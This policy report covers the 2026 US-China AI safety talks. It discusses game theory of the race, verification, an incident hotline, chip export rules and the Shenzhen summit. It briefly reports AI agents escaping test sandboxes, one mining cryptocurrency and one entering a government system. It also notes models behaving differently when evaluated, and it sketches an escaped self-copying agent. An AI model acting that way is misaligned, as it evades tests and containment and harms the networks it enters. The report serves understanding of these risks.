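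China Daily has an interest in making dialogue with China look promising, and the headline and opening of its report stress the practical ideas. But it also printed Lewis's refusal, and neither Chan nor Sheehan predicted a breakthrough.

The optimists at Brookings and the pessimists of late September mostly agreed that a substantive agreement was unlikely. Bresnick thought binding rules were out of reach, and Sheehan recommended technical exchanges partly because they would not immediately require any. They disagreed about the incident channel. Chan thought the governments could build it gradually, starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, while Bresnick and Kritenbrink expected it to fail in a crisis. Both sides could be right, since a channel can handle routine exchanges for years and still go unanswered in an emergency.

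### Competition

Kreps's remark summarizes the argument from competition. If it accepts limits, a government that thinks it leads in AI gives up part of its lead, and one that thinks it can catch up may have to stay in second place.

Both beliefs were plausible in October. American companies still had the best models, but their lead was shrinking. In the week of the Brookings event, China Daily reported, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models only about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The latest figure followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. (User votes on Arena had shown a gap of under 3 percent as early as March, so the trend probably tells us more than the level.)

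A closer race makes limits harder for the American government to accept, because China would catch up sooner if only the United States slowed down. The Chinese government might accept them more easily, since it would lose less from a freeze at 3 percent behind than at 15 percent, but officials who expect to overtake the United States next year would still see a freeze as a bad deal.

#### The prisoner's dilemma

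In mid-September, Yonhap's *'AI 속도조절론' 못마땅한 트럼프…中 추격 속 '죄수의 딜레마'* (2026) described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does what is best for itself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

In a simple example, each government can either limit its most powerful models, for instance by holding them back until they pass safety tests, or race ahead. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for the United States (first number) and China (second number).

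| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **United States races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China limits its models, the United States gets 6 points by doing the same and 8 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by limiting its models and 4 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. So both governments race and get 4 points each, although each would get 6 if both held back. A simple promise to hold back does not solve the problem, because each government would gain by breaking it.

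These scores leave out the danger to both countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the Beijing summit in May that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company builds it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Suppose that each country that races adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and that each country would lose 100 points in a disaster, wherever it began. On average, each government then loses 3 points if one country races and 6 if both do.

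| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −3 | −2, −2 |

If China limits its models now, the United States gets 6 points by limiting and only 5 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if China races, the United States still does slightly better by racing too, with −2 points instead of −3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which an agreement can work if both sides are confident enough in each other. With these scores, a government should limit its models if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will.

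The answer changes quickly with the size of the danger:

- If each racing country adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, racing is still the better choice whatever the other side does.
- At 2.5 points, a government should hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will.
- Above 4 points, a government does better by holding back even if the other one races, so it doesn't need an agreement at all.

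Two governments with identical interests could therefore disagree about whether a deal was worth having because they disagreed about how likely a disaster was. In September 2026, opinions on that likelihood varied widely. ABC News quoted a leading safety researcher at Anthropic who saw a 10 percent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within ten years, while Trump called such fears a conspiracy. Bresnick thought Beijing was confident it could handle the near-term risks. If both governments put the danger close to zero, their situation was the one in the first table, and Kreps was right to expect little from them.

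The temptation to cheat also grows with the size of the prize, and Trump spoke as though the winner would take everything. If racing alone were worth 20 points in the example instead of 8, a government would be tempted to cheat even when its partner kept its word, unless the danger reached 14 percentage points.

#### Who is racing whom

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, rejects the idea of an "AI race." According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Xiao argued in May that the idea obscures how interconnected AI development is, creates incentives that conflict with safety, and worsens mistrust. If she is right, the scores partly result from what officials and executives keep telling each other. But the idea would be hard to give up, because each government can point to the other's real spending and models.

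American companies showed in September that some restraint is possible despite competition. According to ABC News, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman scaled back OpenAI's development and wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness. Neither waited for a Chinese promise. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk, so he did not think American companies could hold back alone for ever.

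The executives may also blame China for pressure they put on each other. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke made this point in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), published on 10 September. If most of the pressure on an American laboratory comes from its American rivals, a deal with China would remove only part of it. But in that case, the US government could slow the race at home without waiting for China.

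The South Korean agency Newspim reported a different objection on 28 September, citing an expert analysis that the two countries were pursuing different goals in AI. According to the analysis, American companies were using huge amounts of capital and computing power to improve the best models, while China was concentrating on efficiency and on spreading AI widely. Martin Chorzempa made a similar point at a Peterson Institute for International Economics event on 6 October, saying that Chinese developers do not need to match American companies everywhere to influence the world market.

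These different aims make a fair bargain harder to design, even though countries with different aims need not collide. A cap on the largest training runs, the months of computation that produce a new model, would mainly hold back American companies. A ban on publishing powerful models for anyone to download would mainly hurt Chinese companies, which have built their international reach on publishing them. Each government would therefore prefer the limit that fell mainly on the other country's companies. They could trade one limit for the other, but that would be far more complicated than anything they had tried to negotiate before.

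Competition is a strong argument against caps and pauses. It is a much weaker argument against commitments that would put neither country behind, such as reporting an accident, and it is no reason to refuse to discuss how to test a model safely.

### Mistrust and verification

In the second table, an agreement depends on how sure each government is that the other will keep its word, and after the summer of 2026 neither had much reason to be sure.

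American officials complained of distillation and spying, and the dispute over rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, was still unresolved. Tiezzi described growing American discontent that China was not fully keeping its promise to restart supplies. Russel was blunter about what the United States had brought home from the summit, saying that pandas are cute but the country needs rare-earth magnets.

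China's main grievance was that the United States was citing national security to restrict Chinese companies. Thorbecke reported a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Bresnick found the same suspicion in Beijing. To those who share it, an American proposal to limit the most powerful models looks much like asking China to impose an export control on itself.

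Each government had also kept the means to hurt the other. By the Beijing summit, the United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, but still strictly controlled the most advanced chips and the machines for making them, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University forum. China had suspended its controls on rare earths, but only until November 2026. The September summit extended the wider trade truce to 10 January 2027.

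After the Beijing summit, both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", and they used the phrase again in September. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* points out in its title that they do not define it the same way, so even shared wording could mislead.

#### Why training runs are harder to check than missiles

An AI model is harder to monitor than a missile silo, which takes a long time to build, stays in one place and shows up in satellite photographs. A model is a file that a company can copy in minutes and move to another country over the internet without outside observers noticing.

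The data centres that train models are easier to find, since they are enormous and use as much electricity as a town. Governments could in theory limit what happens inside them. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company would use more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations to train a model. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations a second, would do 10<sup>20</sup> a second and reach the limit in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

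A satellite could photograph a data centre and its power lines, but one training a forbidden model looks much the same from above as one answering customers' questions. An inspector who came every six months could miss an entire training run. A company could also divide the work between several sites or rent chips in a third country. And as researchers found more efficient methods, models trained within the limit would become more capable each year, so the two governments would have to keep renegotiating it.

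They could instead limit what models can do, and send inspectors to repeat the companies' safety tests. But an inspector needs extensive access to a model to test it properly, and American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models by using them extensively. The Chinese government would have similar worries about letting American inspectors into Chinese laboratories, especially laboratories that work for the armed forces.

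Safety tests can mislead even honest people. Sheehan mentioned at Brookings that some AI systems may behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. An inspector can count a missile correctly even if its owner wants to cheat, but a laboratory can report in good faith that a model is safe and be wrong. A later accident would then look like a broken promise to the other government. This is part of what Lewis meant about missing data, because negotiators cannot define "dangerous" with a number that both sides know how to measure.

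#### Arms control without trust

The usual reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either, and still signed agreements on nuclear weapons. They first limited long-range missiles in the SALT I agreements of 1972, during the Vietnam War. Each country counted the other's launchers by satellite instead of sending inspectors to the launch sites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites.

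SALT I shows that rivals can reach an agreement without trust if they can verify compliance, but that what they can verify strongly affects what they agree to limit. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so the agreement left warheads unlimited, and the United States and the Soviet Union then fitted more of them to each missile. Inspectors began visiting missile sites only after the two countries signed another treaty in 1987. An AI agreement verified through satellites and trade records would probably limit chips and data centres, and the United States and China would then put more effort into getting better models out of the chips they had.

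The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries also began signing in 1972, is a closer and less encouraging parallel. A vaccine laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make weapons, and little of this is visible from outside. The convention has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. A written promise about AI testing, with no means of checking it, would resemble this convention more than SALT I.

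The Cold War reply rebuts only the crude argument that rivals never agree, and leaves Lewis's points about missing data and different views of risk unanswered. For AI, someone would first have to work out what to measure and how to measure it without giving away secrets.

Some useful commitments, such as the 2024 nuclear statement, need little checking because neither government gains much by breaking them. Thorbecke proposed a similarly modest standard for the AI talks. She wrote that each side needed to see enough of the other's fears about AI, and of its response to them, that suspicion did not become an excuse for reckless speed. Meeting that standard would not require trusting Beijing. She also wanted to keep the talks separate from the trade dispute so that nobody could use the most serious risks as bargaining chips.

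That separation was a lot to ask, since the Treasury and Vice Premier He Lifeng were handling both subjects. But her main point holds. In September, analysts told CBS News that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff" as they raced each other (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). If mistrust makes the race more dangerous, it is a reason to talk, even though it is also why little can be expected from the talks.

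### Voluntary commitments and state rules

On 23 September, before the Washington summit had produced anything, NPR's *China and the U.S. agree to talk about AI safeguards* (2026) named long-term mistrust and "a very different set of priorities" as obstacles to an agreement. These priorities differ most clearly in how each government treats AI companies at home.

The Trump administration relied on existing law and a voluntary evaluation system, and Trump wanted to keep it that way. Yonhap reported in mid-September that his advisers were divided over regulation and that Congress had not responded substantially to the risks. Trump also opposed international rules and would say so again at Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

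China's government regulates AI companies directly. Since 2023, companies that offer AI chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to register them with regulators and pass a security assessment. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content. Abroad, China presents itself as a supporter of international bodies. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Xi has spoken in Washington of a shared responsibility to manage AI for good.

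The contrast is less clear than it looks. The US government compelled Anthropic to act in June 2026 with an export control order, which was not a voluntary measure. China's rules deal largely with what chatbots tell the public, including about politics, and Chinese companies still publish powerful models for anyone to download. A government can regulate chatbots strictly without having a system to check whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

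These differences clearly stood in the way of an ambitious agreement, such as a joint regulator or a treaty with common rules for companies. Trump opposed the idea in principle, and the Chinese government was unlikely to let foreigners decide which models its companies could release.

They also complicated a narrower deal in which both governments would promise that companies will test new models before release. China's government could order its companies to comply. The US government had only a voluntary system, so Trump could promise little more than to encourage companies, unless he changed his policy or Congress passed a law. Chinese negotiators could fairly complain that they were offering a legal requirement in return for a voluntary effort. American negotiators could answer that a Chinese order means little if nobody outside China can verify that companies obey it.

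Commitments about the governments' own conduct avoid most of this. Neither country needs an AI law to answer a hotline, warn the other about a stolen model or keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Biden and Xi took the same position on nuclear launches in 2024, although their countries' AI rules had little in common.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also reported for Fortune on 24 September that the two governments were discussing guardrails even as Trump publicly rejected them. This weakens the case for treating his speeches as a guide to what his officials could negotiate, especially since those officials had agreed the wording on the dialogue and the incident channel that same week.

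In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested that the talks leave out subjects on which national policies conflict, including export controls, the publication of models and access to American models. That would make a narrow agreement much easier to reach. But it would also leave out openly published models, which are among the easiest for criminals and terrorists to get, and Bessent had stressed that danger in May.

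## October to 18 November 2026: the narrower agreement under discussion and the disputes around it

While experts explained why binding limits were out of reach, officials in both capitals were working on something smaller. A South China Morning Post article of 23 October, carried by The Star as *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026), reported that the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible deliverable for Shenzhen. The article relied on unnamed sources, and officials could still drop the idea, but it suggests that both governments wanted a result on AI, each on its own terms.

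### What the negotiators were considering

Scott Bessent gave the clearest public list of American aims. He expected the November talks to cover safeguards for advanced AI and a way to send incident alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November. He also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary of the planned talks listed none of these subjects.

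*AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (Scott, 2026) adds joint testing of advanced models, citing the Washington Post. The article calls Shenzhen the leaders' second meeting of the year, when it was their third, so its second-hand details need some caution. But it also cites three people familiar with the preparations, who said AI safeguards were on the agenda.

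Some of these aims were much easier to agree on than others. Xi had already said that AI must develop under human control, so he would have conceded little by accepting a sentence about human authority. Agreeing on the meaning of "consequential" would have been harder, because the word could refer to an air strike, a prison sentence or a refused bank loan. Checks before release would also have been difficult to agree on, because China has legal requirements while the American system is voluntary.

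Joint testing sounds like the most ambitious idea, but in a modest version both governments could download the same openly published model, run the same tests on it and compare their scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, and any differences would show where their methods diverged. Officials would learn nothing about unreleased models, which worry both governments more, but they would learn whether they could measure a danger in the same way.

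At the Brookings discussion on 6 October, Matt Sheehan suggested a similar exchange about sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which companies test models. China Daily quoted him as asking, "How do you actually build sandboxes that are actually going to constrain these models?" American and Chinese laboratories both had reason to want an answer because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and one of Alibaba's had mined cryptocurrency.

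The best argument that a limited agreement was achievable is that a better sandbox or a telephone line would not slow either country's AI development. A government that shared a testing method and got nothing in return would have lost very little.

### A common language for AI risks

On 30 September Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China wanted the two countries to create a "common language" for AI's risks without waiting to settle their competition.

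Without one, each government could keep a promise as it understood the words and still look dishonest to the other. If both promised to report every "serious AI incident", an American official might have in mind an AI agent that breaks into a power company. A Chinese regulator might also include a chatbot that spreads banned political material to millions of people.

Much of the groundwork already existed. The unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and Brookings had run to 14 rounds and led to three reports on AI terminology, according to CISS, Tsinghua's centre for international security. In another text, CISS suggests organising the official dialogue around three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries:

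- Misuse by non-state actors, such as a criminal gang that uses a model to attack banks.
- Malfunction of advanced AI systems, such as an agent that leaves its test environment.
- Systemic risks, such as widespread job losses.

An incident channel could handle misuse and malfunction, but unemployment involves no single event that would prompt an official to call a counterpart. The categories also leave out one government's deliberate use of AI against the other. This omission makes them easier to accept, but each government would still have to decide whether an intrusion came from criminals, a faulty system or the other state.

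The two governments had not settled on a name for the technology. When journalists asked about the American term "super intelligence" on 26 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the US side's choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson treated the name as an American decision, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's account that both leaders had agreed on it. Different names for the field do little harm as long as everyone knows they mean the same thing, but a disagreement about the meaning of "loss of control" would matter more, because an official might have to decide within an hour whether it had happened.

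Diplomats can spend years on a glossary while the technology changes, but they could avoid this by starting with the few terms that an incident channel needs.

#### Chinese statements on AI risk in November

In November, official Chinese writing on AI risk moved closer to the concerns of American safety researchers. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Standards that apply before public release could give Chinese officials something to compare with the pre-release checks Bessent wanted to discuss. They would also widen the gap with the United States if it continued to rely on voluntary measures.

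Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further that month in the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

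Chinese officials who wanted to discuss loss of control could now cite the essay, which had appeared in the Party's own journal. The essay also gives some reason to doubt the view, common in September, that Beijing worried mostly about political stability. But it does not establish China's negotiating position, and China could use the same warning to argue for international rules that mainly restrain American companies.

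### Russia and AI in nuclear weapons

On 11 November, 최 (2026) reported for Newspim in *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율* that the United States, China and Russia were also trying to arrange a separate meeting of their leaders during the APEC gathering. Control of AI in the operation of nuclear weapons would be a main topic, according to the article, which attributes the plan to the South China Morning Post.

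As of 18 November, the meeting was scheduled for the next day. According to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, it would be the first time Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had met together. Trump had said he wanted to talk about nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine.

The simplest possible result was for Russia to join Biden and Xi's 2024 position that people must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Russia's signature would matter because Russia and the United States own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. Joining might also have required more of Russia than of China, because the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, and experts think Russia has kept it.

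Even a three-way statement would not address much of the danger. If an AI system that analyses radar and satellite data reports 200 approaching missiles, a president might have ten minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, but almost everything they knew about the situation would come from the AI system. Rules for AI in warning systems would therefore be more useful than another statement about launch decisions. They would also be much harder to negotiate, because no nuclear power wants to show its rivals how it detects an attack.

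The plan supported the case for a limited result, because all three governments had a strong interest in avoiding an accidental war. But the plan had little to do with the commercial models that Bessent's AI talks were supposed to cover, and success on one subject would not have settled the other.

### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel was the most developed idea for cooperation on AI. The two governments had agreed in September to create it, and Bessent described it as a direct way for either to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Neither government has published a procedure that answers the practical questions any such line raises.

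Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can break into computers, and someone has left the sandbox connected to the internet. The agent copies itself onto a rented server in Singapore, and a copy then gets into the network of a hospital supplier in Guangzhou. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes 16 after four hours and 4,096 after twelve.

#### What counts as an incident

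The governments could require a call when an AI system causes serious harm abroad, when it enters a foreign network without permission, or when its owner can no longer stop it. In the example, the agent enters the Chinese network within a few hours, but serious harm may not be apparent until thousands of machines are affected. In that case, a call required only after serious harm would come too late to be of much use.

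OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If a model entered a Chinese ministry's systems the same way, an entry test would require a call, but a harm test might not.

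Companies now run huge numbers of agents. If an entry test required a call for every minor trespass, the officials receiving the calls would soon stop taking them seriously. A sensible compromise would be to require a call whenever an agent enters a government, hospital or power network, or whenever its owner cannot stop it.

Bessent's phrase about each government's own models leaves it unclear whether the Chinese government would have to report misuse of a Chinese company's model by criminals in a third country. They could download the model, remove its safeguards and attack American hospitals, and the Chinese government might not know about it. Misuse by non-state groups was the danger Bessent had stressed in May, so a channel that left out such cases would miss a large part of its purpose.

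#### Who notices and who calls

The company might discover the escape in its own records, or the supplier in Guangzhou might notice strange traffic first. Neither can use a government line directly. The company has to tell the US government, and its lawyers may want to know more before it does. If engineers take three hours to confirm the escape, and managers and officials take another five to decide what to do, there will be 256 copies before anyone uses the line.

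The American official then needs to know whom to call. Several agencies in each capital are involved in AI, so each country would need one office staffed at all hours by people who understand the technical details and are allowed to discuss them. In July MacCarthy and Schonander recommended pairing senior officials with technical experts in the AI talks, and the same pairing would suit the channel.

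The staff would also need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour so that nobody would have to wonder in a crisis whether it worked. Bresnick and Kritenbrink had doubted that China's leaders would answer when relations were bad. Regular test calls would not force them to answer, but would make it more obvious if one side stopped answering.

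#### What the caller discloses

The hospital supplier needs to know how to recognise the agent and keep it out. The American government could safely share the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers involved and the names of the files the agent leaves behind, without handing over the model.

Explaining how the agent broke in would be harder. If it had found an unknown flaw in common software, Chinese engineers would need the details to repair their systems, but China's intelligence services could use the same details against American computers. American agencies might also be exploiting the flaw. Kyle Chan's plan to start small, which he called "selective sharing", avoids part of this difficulty and is a reasonable way to build a routine. But in a fast-moving emergency, the other side might need the detail that was withheld.

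Governments have solved a similar problem before. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days, and Swedish workers detected the radiation first. Later that year, governments negotiated a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear accident if the radiation may harm other countries. The report must include details such as the time, place, likely cause and nature of the release. The United States and China are both parties to the convention. Its drafters had an easier task, however, because a damaged reactor does not move and knowing the cause of an accident does not help anyone copy the reactor.

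#### What the receiver does

The Chinese official should confirm receipt of the message, have engineers check the details and block the agent, and then tell the Americans what the engineers found. Meanwhile, the official should ask the armed forces and intelligence services not to retaliate. From Guangzhou, an escaped American agent would look much like an American cyberattack. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed this confusion among the open questions in September, and Christopher LaRoche made the same point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes.

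A call can make an accident seem more likely, but it cannot prove that the incident was one, because an attacker could also call and lie. Suppose that Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect the Americans to call after 80 percent of accidents, and to make a false call after 20 percent of attacks. A call then lowers their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 percent to 20 percent, while the absence of a call raises it to 80 percent.

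Once a line exists, silence therefore becomes suspicious, so vague rules about when to call are dangerous. If the Americans call after only 40 percent of accidents, because they think the rest are too minor to report, an incident with no call has about a 57 percent chance of being an attack. Chinese officials who still expect a call after most accidents will put that chance at 80 percent, so a badly defined channel could make them more likely to retaliate by mistake. Details that engineers can check, such as server addresses, would reduce that risk because they make a false call harder to sustain.

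#### What was still unsettled on 17 November

By 17 November, two days before the summit, the governments had published little beyond the channel's purpose.

| Step | Position on 17 November |
|---|---|
| Deciding what counts | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Detecting an incident | No published rule on what companies must report to their governments for the channel |
| Making the call | A direct line planned, but no named offices or staff |
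| Disclosing information | No published list, only outside proposals such as Chan's |
| Responding | No published procedure |

Officials may have settled more in private. But companies would have to detect most incidents, and they cannot follow a secret definition. LaRoche argued that the two countries lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A pilot could have started before either was fully settled. Two named offices, a short list of reportable events and a weekly test call would have been a realistic result for Shenzhen, and more useful than a long statement of principles.

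### The disputes of the last weeks

Relations over technology got worse as the summit approached. Shortly before an internet conference in Wuzhen in early November, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. Tao (2026), in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, mentions the order alongside the presence of Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft at the Wuzhen exhibition. Such a ban does not rule out talks with China about accidents, but it probably did not help Chinese officials who had to argue at home that the United States wanted cooperation.

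#### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November. Reuters reported that he had admitted to an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Associated Press described the woman as an alleged Chinese spy in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

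The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO* quotes China's government calling the spying allegations "purely unsubstantiated". Megaspeed said Alice Huang had left in 2025 and had no current role there, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026).

The policy question was whether restricted chips had reached China. The US Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips. According to ABC News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026), the scandal made that investigation front-page news a week before the summit and threatened to intensify the rivalry over AI.

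It also removed an influential public opponent of strict limits on chip sales to China. BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026), a Reuters article, calls Huang the AI industry's biggest champion. After his resignation, few people in Washington would have wanted to argue for looser controls.

The scandal's direct effect on the talks seems to have been small. Stan reported on 18 November that US officials had told CNBC Trump did not plan to raise it with Xi. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, predicted that it would "be in the room" anyway. He may have been right about the mood, but the scandal's clearest consequence was a new set of rules on chips.

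#### The chip restrictions of 16 November

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them without bringing them into China. A data centre operator in Malaysia buys the chips, and engineers in Shanghai log in over the internet to train their model.

On Monday 16 November, as Trump began his trip, the US Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to close this route. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, and CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describe most of its terms:

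- The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China. This wording comes from a CNN report that *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites.
- Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil need US licences for advanced chips, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up in China.
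- Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences.
- Chip exporters and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers.
- Systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The Commerce Department skipped the usual public comment period. It had promised early in 2025 to replace a set of Biden-era chip rules, but did nothing for well over a year. In the meantime, Reuters reported, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

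The department also said that it had not written the rule. The National Security Council and the Treasury had written it, and the Treasury was also leading the AI talks with China. Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the issue earlier in November, so the rule partly reflected a struggle within the administration. To Chinese negotiators, however, it meant that the Treasury had just made it harder for Chinese companies to train their models while offering to cooperate on AI safety.

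Some in Beijing already suspected that American safety proposals were a form of containment, and the rule gave them fresh evidence. It also gave the United States less reason to negotiate a limit on AI development, because Washington could try to slow China without offering anything in return. But a Treasury that had just been tough on chips could more easily defend a modest AI agreement against critics at home.

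China could have responded by refusing to discuss AI safety until the United States relaxed its controls, as its officials had wanted in Geneva. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for some kind of Chinese response. Reuters noted that Trump often made threats or took action over technology before meeting Chinese leaders, so the timing may have surprised Beijing less than outsiders. The rule had made the proposed AI agreement harder to defend in Beijing, but the leaders still discussed it when the summit went ahead three days later.

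#### The expiring trade truce

The trade truce would run out on 10 January 2027, 52 days after the summit. In September, analysts had thought the AI channel would matter more in the long run than extending the truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). But new tariffs could hurt companies in both countries within weeks, so trade had a stronger claim on the leaders' time. US officials said before the meeting that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. Bessent and He Lifeng were responsible for both subjects, so time spent on tariffs or rare earths left them less time for AI.

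The deadline could also have helped. Scott reported that a senior US official had said before the summit that Shenzhen would bring no further progress on the Board of Trade's plan to cut tariffs. Leaders usually want something to announce, and an AI hotline would not have reduced either country's exports. But a quarrel over tariffs could have ended cooperation on AI as well. The two leaders removed the immediate danger by agreeing at Shenzhen to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

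On 18 November, a few hours before Trump landed, Xi told business leaders in Shenzhen that Asia-Pacific economies should coordinate more closely on AI. A risk analyst in Stan's report still thought an AI security hotline was possible. But the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI dialogue they had promised to hold in November.

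## 19 and 20 November 2026: what the Shenzhen summit produced on AI

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on Thursday 19 November, but their governments appear to have published no joint text about it. Claims about what the two sides agreed come mostly from remarks by Trump and Bessent, and the only official written account of the conversation is Chinese.

| Statement | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|
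| Guardrails for AI are a good thing | Trump, 19 November | Spoken; absent from China's readout |
| AI must always remain under human control | Xi, 19 November | Written in China's readout, as Xi's view |
| The two countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" | Trump, 19 November | Written in China's readout, as Trump's view |
| Humans must take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent, 20 November | Spoken, on television; absent from China's readout |

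### The written accounts

China's readout is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, republished on 20 November in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). It contains one sentence on AI from each leader. Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump called for closer cooperation "in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence".

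Xinhua's account uses the phrase "the two sides agreed" only once, for the leaders' decision to draw up an action plan for what both governments call "strategic stability". On AI, it reports what Xi said the two countries should do, but does not report that Trump accepted it.

AI could still end up in the action plan. Xi said relations now depended on "concrete action" to carry out what the leaders had already agreed, and in September they had agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. But the readout mentions neither, and gives no contents or deadline for the plan. Xi praised the results of cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, but spoke of AI only as work still to do.

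Trump's sentence is harder to interpret. The United States sells farm products and energy to China, so he may have been thinking of business as much as safety. If so, he was not offering better chips. Bessent said the next day that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

Xinhua used "AI" for Xi and "super intelligence" for Trump in the same report. This fits the Chinese Foreign Ministry's position in September that the name was an American choice.

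Much less is available from the American side. The White House published long fact sheets after the Beijing and Washington summits, but appears to have published none after Shenzhen. Its 19 November release, *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), promotes a live interview Trump gave Fox News from the city. The interview can be evidence of what Trump thinks, but not of what the Chinese government accepted.

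In this respect Shenzhen was a step back from Washington. In September the two governments published nearly identical sentences on the AI dialogue and the incident channel, so each could later hold the other to them. After Shenzhen, an American official who wanted to remind China of its promises on AI could cite only a television interview.

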